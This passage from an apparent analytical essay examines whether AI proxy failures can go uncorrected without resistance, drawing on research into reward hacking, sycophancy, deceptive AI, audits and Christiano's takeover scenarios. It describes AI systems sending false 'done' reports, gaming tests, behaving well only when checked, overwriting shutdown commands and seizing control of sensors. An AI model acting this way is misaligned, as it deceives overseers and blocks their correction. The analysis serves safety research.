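Suppose that ordinary work earns 10 points and that the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. By giving up one point, the agent can mislead them and cut the chance of a press to 10%. If shutting down earns nothing, the agent averages 8.1 points by misleading them and 5 by working normally. Raising the shutdown score to 10 changes those averages to 9.1 and 10, so the agent does better by working normally. A much higher shutdown score would give it a reason to get the button pressed. In this simple case, Soares and colleagues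 suggest setting the shutdown score, $c$, equal to the best available ordinary score, so that the agent gains nothing by steering the programmers either way.

In this model, lying to the programmers and physically blocking the button are equivalent, since both lower the chance of a press.

The formula also shows why indifference to shutdown doesn't guarantee honesty. Soares and colleagues assume that the ordinary score may be flawed. Suppose it rewards approval, so that a false "done" earns 10 points and an honest admission of failure earns 6. The programmers press the button after half of the admissions but never after "done", because then nothing seems to be wrong. With $c = 10$, admitting the failure earns 8 points on average and the false report earns 10. The agent therefore sends the false report, even though it would shut down at once if anyone pressed the button.

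Soares and colleagues expect that a capable agent penalized for deception would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer to remove the incentive to deceive, but none of the methods they examined met all their requirements.

### Where each hidden failure puts pressure

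The failures described in earlier sections threaten different premises:

| Hidden failure | Premise it threatens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A false "done", with the errors in a log | 1, slightly | The evidence exists, but someone has to look at the log or try the result |
| A wrong program that passes an evaluator's tests | 1 | The person checked and found nothing |
| Harmful advice to a small group of users | 1 | Average behaviour hardly changes |
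| Flattery that users enjoy | 1 and 2 | Users have little reason to complain, and the developer's figures look good |
| Invented citations | 2 | Researchers know about the problem, yet released models still have it |
| A write-up that misleads an AI reviewer | 3 | The check fails, although neither system need oppose correction |
| Cheating that extends to attacks on other systems | 4 | Training on a faulty score has produced aggressive behaviour |
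| A schemer's concealment | None | Premise 3 already makes an exception for systems like this |

Most of these failures threaten premise 1 or 2, and the system's attitude to correction makes little difference to either.

### Whether failures show up in time

The best argument for premise 1 is that large failures leave many traces. If a fault affects millions of people, each of them has a chance to notice it, and one careful observer may be enough.

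In the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky describes how manufacturers crash test cars and drivers try new models on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. A fault that testing misses usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. He thinks much medical, chemical and software research, and most AI research, is similar in that faults can usually be found in testing or fixed after limited harm. He wishes this were true of AI safety research too, but gives four reasons why it may not be.

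He names one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his use of performance-enhancing drugs. Suppose developers change a model's training and then catch the model deceiving people less often. It may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deception or at judging when it would be caught.

Armstrong knew what he was hiding, but the same problem can arise without that knowledge. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure and its testers can see 60 of them. If the developers remove 54 of the visible kinds and none of the other 40, visible failures fall by 90% but total failures by only 54%. The share of failures that testers can't see rises from 40% to 87%. This happens without the model adapting to the tests, because its developers fixed only faults they could see.

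Karnofsky's other reasons are less relevant to passive failure:

- A system might behave well while people have power over it and badly once it has power over them, like the daughters in *King Lear*. In its full form this requires a system that recognises the difference, though an ordinary system can also fail because its real work differs from its tests.
- Researchers might lack dangerous systems to study and have to learn from weaker ones, as medical researchers learn from mice. This problem has eased, since Anthropic could train and study a model like Hacker-Opus.
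- Systems far more capable than people might defeat safety methods that worked on earlier ones, without anyone noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the point. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Attributing harm to social media recommendations is much harder, and researchers still dispute the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that flatters people about their decisions seems closer to social media, because its users may never learn how things would have gone with better advice.

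Their case also depends on organisations testing a system on less critical work for long enough to reveal its faults before giving it more responsibility. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it sufficiently without aligning it. If advanced AI spreads quickly, people may come to depend on a system before its less obvious faults appear.

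### Whether people who notice will act

Premise 2 is plausible because faulty products are expensive for the companies that sell them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving companies with better safety practices have done better commercially. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader. Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage poorly controlled AI in general, and regulation to help where the market isn't enough.

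These companies faced consequences for failures that regulators and the public could see. If a failure pleases customers, the same commercial pressure can discourage companies from fixing it. The GPT-4o release is a partial exception to premise 2, because some testers sensed a problem and OpenAI launched the update anyway. "Noticing" a problem therefore has to mean understanding it well enough to persuade whoever makes the decision, not just vaguely suspecting it.

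Users may not correct an AI's answer even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The report also cites a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. So relying on AI can weaken both the habit of correcting it and the skill needed to notice its errors.

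### Whether anything else can break the chain

The strongest reason to believe premise 3 is that ordinary obstacles to correction don't adapt when people try to overcome them. Careless people can start being careful, and a broken gauge won't develop a new fault to evade their checks. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, didn't adapt to get around the white lines that helped its raters judge depth. A resisting system, by contrast, might respond to each new check by evading it.

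Even so, premise 3 is too strong as written. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Sensing can fail because a measure is biased, too coarse or too slow. Decisions can stall, and interventions can come too late. A failure at any of these steps can prevent correction, even if the AI would accept it.

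Safety engineers have long taken a similar view. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries that treats accidents as failures of control in a whole system of people, machines and rules. Such a system can become dangerous even when every part works as intended. The GPT-4o release is close to being an example, because the new reward and the A/B test both measured what users liked, as intended.

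These examples show that correction can fail without resistance, but not that it will keep failing. Chin and colleagues define control so broadly that even a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook lacks some of it. They also note that losing control at one level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore defend a weaker premise 3, that only resistance can block correction *permanently*. This is enough for the conclusion, and the GPT-4o case fits it well. To refute the weaker premise, a critic would have to show how people could remain unable to correct a system that never resisted them.

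### Whether proxy failure leads to resistance

Premise 4 fits the simplest cases, such as the robot hand. An agent can also learn to write "done" without learning anything about shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a boat-racing program that circled the same targets to collect points and never finished the race. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

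The objection is that more capable systems may not stay so simple. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, even if it knows its programmers intended a different one. Carlsmith's argument depends on a similar step. He and the sceptics may therefore agree that resistance is what makes a failure so hard to correct, but disagree about whether training on faulty proxies will produce resistance.

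A faulty proxy probably won't make an AI resist correction unless the AI can also plan and understand how people might respond, but developers are deliberately building systems with both abilities. Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument by Ngo and others that RLHF will encourage models to knowingly exploit flaws in their feedback, form misaligned goals and seek power to pursue them.

The evidence for this progression is incomplete. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of reward hacking with positive results, including evidence that a model that learns simple cheating can go on to tamper directly with its own reward. But the rates were low, and neither study confirmed that this happens under natural conditions. Hacker-Opus is a more serious warning about premise 4, because rewarding a faulty score made it much more aggressive. But it showed no sign of planning beyond its current task, so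 the experiment doesn't establish that such training would make a model protect itself from later correction.

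## Whether the line between resisting and not resisting is coherent

The claim that only a resisting system can escape correction (premise 3) depends on what "resisting" means. People use the word in at least four ways:

- *Motive*: the system has an aim that staying uncorrected would serve, and it acts on that aim.
- *Conduct*: the system obstructs shutdown or retraining, or answers falsely when someone asks about a failure.
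- *Effect*: the system's behaviour makes correction less likely.
- *Adaptation*: the system's concealment changes after a repair, so that some of it survives.

Carlsmith describes power-seeking AI in terms of motive, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes active loss of control in terms of conduct. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control by its effect, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception and resistance only as possible sources. Uuk and colleagues use two of these meanings. They say that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is an effect, but the systems they study have a motive.

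The choice makes a large difference to the five cases that separated the definitions of deception:

| Case | Motive | Conduct | Effect | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Only if repeating the error counts as a false answer | Slightly, if its link to a source stops people checking | No |
| Stuck gauge | No | Only if looking at the dial counts as asking | Yes | No |
| Flattering reviewer | Not shown | Depends on its answer when someone asks for a frank opinion | Yes, because pleased users rarely complain | Possibly, over several rounds of retraining |
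| Agent that omits an error | Not shown | No, if it admits the failure when asked | Yes | Possibly, over several rounds of retraining |
| Schemer | Yes | Only when obstruction would pay | Yes | Yes, if it is capable enough |

Nearly every system counts as resisting if we judge by effect, but only the schemer clearly does if we judge by motive. The schemer may not count as resisting if we judge by conduct, because a patient one would comply with every request until it was in a position to refuse.

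### Motive

Motive is what makes resistance frightening, but it is hard to establish when a system's behaviour might be a bundle of habits.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to process loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The researchers had deliberately biased the rewards towards applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which conveyed the bias without triggering the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a reflex of writing more critically about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, since the training was so narrow, but they think further investigation would be needed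 to tell.

They suggest putting a model in closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe. To test for resistance, researchers could tell an agent in half its tasks that any failure it reports will lead to retraining, and in the other half that nobody will retrain it. An agent with a motive to avoid correction should hide more failures in the first half, while an agent that aims only for a good score on the current task should hide them equally often in both.

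Anthropic's Hacker-Opus would probably do the same, since it showed no sign of planning beyond its current task. Such a system has a motive to hide a failure but no motive to avoid correction, even though hiding the failure keeps the system uncorrected.

Direct tests of shutdown are hard to interpret too. In one experiment, models solving a series of maths problems were instructed to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Summerfield and colleagues point out that experiments like this often give a model two conflicting goals, so some wavering is to be expected. They propose a mundane control in which the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much about dessert, the original result can be explained without a wish to survive. This explanation is weaker where the model had explicit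 instructions to allow the shutdown, since those should have settled the conflict.

Consistency offers another clue. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models repeat the same tasks, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can be split into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. The share of error that comes from variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. A model with a settled aim of avoiding disconnection would presumably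 have answered more consistently.

Consistent behaviour does not show a motive, because a gauge stuck at "full" is consistent and has none. A habit of flattery that training has rewarded would also show up mostly as bias, meaning consistent error. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent pursuit of wrong goals to be less likely, and they conclude that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

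### Conduct

An agent's conduct is easier to observe than its motives. People can see whether it stops when told to, and can compare its answer to a direct question with the record of what it did. Judged by their conduct, Greenblatt's agents mostly didn't resist.

Nobody can observe how a system responds to correction until someone tries to correct it. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort incoming fault reports, and the agent has learned to close reports about its own work as duplicates because a short queue scored well in training. It would admit this at once if anyone asked, and it would accept retraining. But no one asks, because the agent closes the reports that would prompt the question before a person sees them.

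If closing the reports counts as obstruction because it keeps people from asking questions, then so do an unusually reassuring write-up and a record of good work. Obstruction would then be defined by its effect on people rather than by what the system does.

Defining resistance by conduct can also cover too much. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a seahorse emoji exists, and says yes when a user asks whether it is sure. It has given a false answer about a failure, so the definition would count this as resistance. The definition could exclude this case by requiring that the model knew its answer was false, but then we would again have to establish what goes on inside the model.

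Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) imagines an AI that gets past its overseers without openly obstructing anyone. The AI designs experiments for a biology lab run by people, and its developers have trained it to abandon any line of thought that leads towards deception. It notices that longer instructions bring disproportionately longer delays, which occur because the operators are reading the long ones and often discarding them. The AI remembers none of these rejections, because its developers left interrupted cases out of its training so that it wouldn't learn to avoid interruption. From the delays it does remember, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that a very long list of instructions would lock up the lab for 200 years.

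The AI can't think about how to avoid the operators' review, because its training blocks such thoughts. But it still has a general habit of working around obstacles. It converts the problem into an abstract network, as it does for strategy games, with numbers for how carefully each operator tends to check. A search of the network produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send the long list after a dozen or so short ones.

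Soares argues that the deception comes more from the AI's situation than from any deceptive trait. Avoiding review would help the AI finish its work, and a good general problem-solver tends to find things that help. Developers could change the situation so that deceiving them brought no advantage. Otherwise they would have to ensure that the AI's useful habits of thought never combined to exploit that advantage, which Soares thinks would take a deep understanding of how the AI works.

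The essay calls its own story fanciful and offers no evidence that real systems behave this way. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would need anything so elaborate when a more mundane route should be available. His objection makes the story less believable, but it hardly helps the developers, since a mundane route would be easier to stumble on. Xu also objected that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would also fail to keep up as the AI became more capable.

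The imagined AI doesn't disobey an order or tell a lie. It is unclear whether it has a motive to avoid review, because it can't represent review as such. But it plainly resists if resistance is judged by effects.

### Effect

Regulators and safety reports have good reason to define loss of control by its effect, because their concern is the result, whatever caused it. The 2026 edition of the international report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, refers to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", without specifying a cause.

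Defining resistance as anything that makes correction less likely produces strange results. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" would resist repair, because a driver who trusts it won't take the car to a garage. "Less likely" also needs a comparison. A large language model is harder to correct than a spreadsheet, so every language model resists when compared with a spreadsheet.

A fairer comparison is with the same system reporting its failures accurately. If an accurate report would lead to a fix 80% of the time, and a false report of "done" leads to one 20% of the time, the false report lowers the chance of correction by 60 percentage points. People could estimate this difference, but by this measure nearly every undetected proxy failure would count as resistance, because people rarely correct failures they haven't noticed.

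Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that misalignment can't be inferred from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Intentions are hard to observe, so after almost any bad outcome people can say that they didn't intend it. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system would have done well by what people wanted and knew then. If transformers later caused severe harm, it would count as misaligned in retrospect under a standard based only on consequences. Negligence law avoids this by basing liability on what was knowable when the person acted.

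Resistance also can't be judged by whether a correction happened. A schemer caught on its first day hasn't prevented any correction, and a perfectly cooperative system might go uncorrected for years because its developer went bankrupt. So the standard has to be set beforehand. An auditor could specify what an accurate report would contain and how people normally respond to one, then estimate how much a system's actual reports would change that response. This avoids relying on hindsight, but the gauge would still count as resisting.

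In some cases the standard was clearly in place beforehand. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The agent broke a limit it had itself recorded, so its conduct was misaligned regardless of the damage that followed.

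### Adaptation

A system's concealment can return in a new form after each fix even when nothing in the system plans it. Calling this resistance seems natural because a gauge, by contrast, stays repaired once someone has fixed it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve computer programs, describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs, called digital organisms, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise.

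The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, a 50% chance of copying fast afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism mid-run if it would have copied faster than its ancestors.

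The organisms had no idea that anyone was testing them. Ofria's system deleted the mutants it could detect, and the descendants of the rest replaced them. *thoughts on solving deep deception 1*, a response to Soares's essay, concludes that the deception was more a property of the environment and its overseer than of the organisms.

Repeated retraining could do the same to a flattering chatbot. Suppose 80% of its reviews are frank, 15% contain open praise, 4% exaggerate real strengths, and 1% leave out the draft's faults. Users like all three kinds of flattery, so each scores one point more than a frank review. In each round of retraining, testers take three points off every kind of flattery they have learned to recognise. In the standard account of RLHF, with a training strength of 1, a round multiplies the frequency of each kind of review by $e^r$, where $r$ is its score relative to a frank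 review, and then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

| Stage | Frank | Open praise | Exaggerated strengths | Omitted faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Round 1, penalising open praise | 84% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| Round 2, penalising exaggeration as well | 90% | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |
| Round 3, with the same penalties | 80% | Almost none | 0.2% | 20% |

After two rounds, flattery has halved, and the developers have good reason to be pleased. After the third, there is as much flattery as at the start, and nearly all of it takes the form that testers haven't learned to recognise. This happened because the developers penalised the forms they could see and went on rewarding the rest, not because the chatbot chose it.

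These figures are invented, and I know of no evidence that a released chatbot has followed this path.

The sequence also requires that the subtler forms already occur occasionally and that pleasing users still earns extra reward. If developers removed that reward, omissions would have no advantage over frank reviews.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives some reason to think that one form of sycophancy could survive a repair that removes another. It distinguishes between accommodating out of warmth, agreeing for social reasons and yielding to avoid conflict, and it advises developers to target the underlying mode instead of its surface expression. But it also found that these modes largely share the same circuitry, so a repair to the shared part might weaken all of them.

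Whether the chatbot adapts depends on whether "the chatbot" means a single finished version, which is fixed, or the series of versions, which changes because of the developers' own penalties.

### What the training process "knows"

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, but it uses "knowingly" very broadly. Under its more precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model, its training or both. It is enough that a probe could read the factor from the model's activations, even if the model can't put it into words.

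Extrinsic reasons for harm are facts about the AI's surroundings. Suppose an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. Shah and colleagues call this a *mistake* because the harm depended on something the AI couldn't have known.

Sycophancy is one of their examples of misalignment. Its intrinsic reasons might be that raters gave better feedback to answers matching their own views, and that part of the model infers what the user thinks and adjusts the answer. In another example, a trading system earns reward for making money and a penalty for getting caught trading on inside information. Training might then select a system that "honestly" believes its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. It would sincerely deny wrongdoing, although its training had rewarded undetected fraud.

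Raters may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that sycophancy was largely established before preference training in the open models it tested. Shah and colleagues' definition would still apply, because training also includes the example answers that developers choose for a model to imitate.

They separate misalignment from mistakes because the remedies differ. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they aim for "informed oversight". This means overseers know everything the system knew when it produced an output, including biases it can't report, and endorse only outputs that deserve it.

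The boundary isn't always clear. Faulty training data counts as an intrinsic reason, which suggests that the seahorse error is misalignment. Yet when an AI took a joke seriously and advised putting glue on pizza, Shah and colleagues classified this as a mistake. Their overview also gives "the AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment. That description fits a scheming AI much better than a chatbot that learned to agree with people.

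The definition is useful for the flattering reviewer because it doesn't require the finished model to have a motive. It also gives a precedent for treating the training process as part of the system, and that larger system can adapt.

Even this broad use of "knows" is hard to apply to a case from ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* In it, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after any proposed action, and a planner chooses the action with the best predicted readings. The sensors might show smiling people because people are happy, or because the action tampered with the sensors. ARC asks what would follow if the predictor couldn't distinguish these two causes.

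Its analogy is a test for prime numbers devised by Fermat. To test a number $n$, pick a smaller number $a$ at random and check whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod{n},$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, and almost everything else fails. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A program that knew primes only through this test might search for a prime with some rare extra property and return a Carmichael number. Nothing in the program would register the difference.

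The predictor might have no way to represent whether its sensors were genuine. The planner would tamper with them if that were easier than making people happy. If developers then strengthened the sensors, the planner would switch to any form of tampering that still worked and was easier than the real task. ARC warns that repeated strengthening could produce a system that works well for a long time and then fails catastrophically.

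Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly classify this case. The system can't predict whether the readings will be genuine, which makes the harm look like a mistake. But its developers selected actions by how good the readings looked, which is a design flaw. ARC grants that someone could say this is "not an alignment failure", depending on what they mean by knowledge and intent. It advises against saying so while those words are so vague, because people could then use their definitions to dismiss failures they don't understand.

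The case is theoretical. ARC has no example of a function in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no known efficient method can separate them. Even primes don't qualify, because better tests exist. Still, ARC puts only about a 20% chance on a general principle that different mechanisms can always be told apart being true in a form strong enough to rule out tampering. One of its fallback ideas is to strengthen sensors until no one could tamper with them without "trying". The planner might then contain the difference that the predictor lacks, and overseers could look for it there.

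### An audit that separates the cases

With so many borderline cases, it is tempting to drop the distinction altogether. A simple audit shows why it is worth keeping.

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs fail, and an auditor checks outputs at random. If the auditor recognises a share $r$ of the failures, each check finds one with probability $0.05r$. The chance that $n$ checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05r)^n.$$

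| Share of failures the auditor recognises | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 59 |
| Half | 119 |
| A tenth | 598 |
| A hundredth | 5,990 |
| None | No number is enough |

When failures are well hidden, the audit needs more checks but still works. If better training lets the auditor recognise half the failures instead of a tenth, the audit needs about four-fifths fewer checks.

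Suppose the system behaves well whenever someone checks it and fails only when no one does. The checked outputs then contain no failures, so neither more checks nor a more skilled auditor would help. The auditor has to make the checks indistinguishable to the system from ordinary work, for example by sampling saved records after the work is done.

Smith and colleagues defend the distinction on similar grounds. Sycophancy is easy to measure from behaviour, so developers can probably reduce it by adjusting training and measuring again, but a strategic deceiver that understood its situation might subvert the measurement. This is a good reason to concentrate research on strategic deception, though Smith and colleagues don't dismiss the harm that other kinds of deception can do.

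However, the audit depends on whether failures vary with checking, whatever the reason. Ofria's organisms had no motive, yet they behaved well whenever they recognised the test. If a model had learned to be careful in anything resembling an exam, an audit could miss its failures in the same way.

A system may also recognise only some checks. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well on those, its failure rate among checked outputs is 0.5%, and a perfect auditor needs 598 checks. An auditor who recognises only a tenth of failures needs the same number for an ordinary system, so the results alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Drawing the checks from saved records would, because the number needed would fall to 59 for the system that recognises checks and stay at 598 for the ordinary one.

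### Three verdicts

The distinction can be coherent even though nearly every case counts as resisting under some of the four meanings and not under others, because each meaning can be clear on its own. If resisting is defined by conduct, we can say whether an agent admitted its failure, and if it is defined by effect, we can estimate how much the agent's report reduced the chance of a fix. The error is to switch between meanings, for instance by inferring that an agent's failures will come to light because it answers honestly when asked.

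The better-supported view is that the distinction is coherent but a matter of degree. A system's failures can depend completely, partly or not at all on whether it is being checked, and people can measure this by comparing the failure rate in announced tests with the rate in saved records. Adaptation comes in degrees too, because a repair can remove most of a fault or almost none. Motives may also be partial in a system whose aims shift from one attempt to the next.

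This verdict leaves the argument about correction largely untouched, because an argument can rely on a distinction that has a blurred boundary. What damages it is that no single meaning of "resists" makes both premise 3 and premise 4 secure:

| Meaning of "resists" | Premise 3: only a resisting system can break the chain | Premise 4: proxy failure alone doesn't produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | False as stated, since people can miss a failure that serves no aim | Plausible for simple systems, disputed for capable ones |
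| Conduct | False as stated, since people may never ask | Plausible for agents that admit failures |
| Effect | Nearly true by definition | False, since a hidden failure makes correction less likely |
| Adaptation | False as stated, since people can miss a failure that never changes | Doubtful, since retraining on a flawed measure can produce it |

If resistance is defined by its effect, premise 3 holds, but hidden proxy failures count as resistance, so premise 4 fails. If it is defined by motive or conduct, premise 4 is easier to defend, but ordinary failures can go uncorrected without any resistance. The argument looks convincing only when "resists" is read broadly in premise 3 and narrowly in premise 4.

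The third verdict, that the distinction is coherent but can't support premise 3, is therefore the most accurate. The distinction is worth keeping because an auditor who knows whether a system's failures depend on checking knows which remedy to try. But a system whose failures don't depend on checking may still go uncorrected, because the auditor may not recognise any of them as failures.

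## Whether hidden failure without resistance could become uncorrectable

The weaker form of the argument about correction, that only resistance can block it *permanently*, still holds. If a failure stays hidden this year, someone may find it next year, and they can still fix it if the system doesn't resist.

In principle, people can always switch off a system that never resists. "Uncorrectable" must therefore mean that they can no longer tell what needs correcting, or that giving up the system would mean losing more than anyone will accept. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, wrote the two best-known accounts of such a future.

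### Getting what people can measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) opens by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. A persuader can try many approaches and keep whatever works, but trial and error can't guide someone helping Bob decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

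Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching any measurable goal. People respond by building proxies for what they care about, but over time the proxies stop measuring it accurately. A city might judge its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Under enough pressure, the easiest way to improve those figures is to hide failures and suppress complaints.

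For a while, people can repair the proxies by noticing the problem, choosing a better measure and banning the worst abuses. But as the whole system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to work out by reasoning. People then use trial and error to make the repairs as well, and that process also selects for something easy to measure.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers can disagree about whether the situation is bad. A country that slows its adoption of AI falls behind its rivals.

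In Part II, "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence, and these score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. They behave well until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, and then they stop. The failure in Part I doesn't require schemers like these.

Even Part I involves some resistance, though. Christiano expects large attempts at reform to run into the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. A system that suppresses complaints about the police will also suppress the complaints that might have led someone to replace it. By the four meanings of "resists" in the previous section, this is resistance in effect, and it requires no motive to avoid correction.

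### Adding a sensor after every fraud

In 2021 Christiano told a second story, which Redwood Research cites as one way that faults like those in today's AI systems could lead to a takeover. In it, AI systems come to run factories, investments and defence. People can no longer judge the systems' decisions directly, so they judge them by whether accounts grow, products sell and cities survive simulated wars.

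Some of the results are fake. For example, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can make the messages coming out of it look fine.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise any system whose fraud is later discovered, so the systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud. They audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and watch the cities by satellite. The fixes work, at least in the sense that reports of trouble become rare.

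But AI systems also build and maintain the sensors, and the world the sensors record gets harder to understand. When people investigate a warning, some AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Others, trained to be sceptical, always find a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Real warnings start to look like false ones, and people become numb to both. A country could still shut everything down, but doing so alone would make it militarily irrelevant, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

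Finally, machines break into the sensors, seize data centres and permanently fill the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. They have always tried to produce outcomes that people would judge good in hindsight, including during the Ponzi scheme, and controlling the evidence has become the surest way to do it.

The story ends in resistance by any definition, so it isn't a case of failure without resistance. The machines also plan from early on, for example by wording a financial statement so that an auditor won't look too closely. Christiano counts all of them as misaligned because they do things they could easily predict their operators wouldn't want. Their behavior goes well beyond that of a chatbot that has picked up a habit of flattery. He also doesn't present the story as his best guess, since it assumes that alignment is harder and society more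 competent than he expects.

The story is useful here because people in it lose the ability to tell true reports from false ones before any machine uses force against them. If systems that don't plan could cause the same loss, hidden failure could become uncorrectable without any resistance from those systems.

### Losing control by losing sight

People could lose the ability to correct an AI system even if it does not resist. Chin and colleagues describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which a failure of sensing alone can be enough to lose control. When ice crystals briefly blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the readings became unreliable and the crew ultimately lost control, even though the aircraft had not resisted them.

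A crash is impossible to miss, but their example of a bus company is closer to a hidden failure. The company cuts routes that look little used in the data from its timetable app, although elderly passengers rarely use the app. Once a route is gone, its passengers can't show up in the data, and the company's figures may look better than before.

AI can also take over the measuring itself. Chin and colleagues cite a report that results became less accurate when AI simulations of public opinion replaced polls of real people. An election will eventually reveal that error, but many measures are never checked against an outcome like an election result.

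They add that people often regain control once they fix the underlying fault, as a driver can recover from a skid. The loss becomes permanent when it destroys something people need in order to recover. For a hidden failure, that would be independent evidence, the skill to judge it, or a workable alternative to the system.

### Four conditions

Failures could stay hidden for good if four things were true together:

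- people's ability to check AI work falls behind AI's ability to produce it;
- the people who evaluate AI depend on reports from AI;
- different systems make the same errors;
- going back is expensive.

If any one of these conditions is missing, people can still correct the failure. For instance, if they can easily go back to what they did before, they can stop using a system on suspicion alone.

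Checks have missed some problems and found others. After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It also found that about half of the environments in which it trained Mythos 5.1 to use a computer either rewarded cheating or left a way to cheat. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, older models hadn't been able to find these loopholes, and Anthropic hadn't checked again with newer ones. There may also be less time for such checks in future. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

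Newer models also seem more likely to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices changed, so the rise makes the audit results less certain but does not show that they are wrong.

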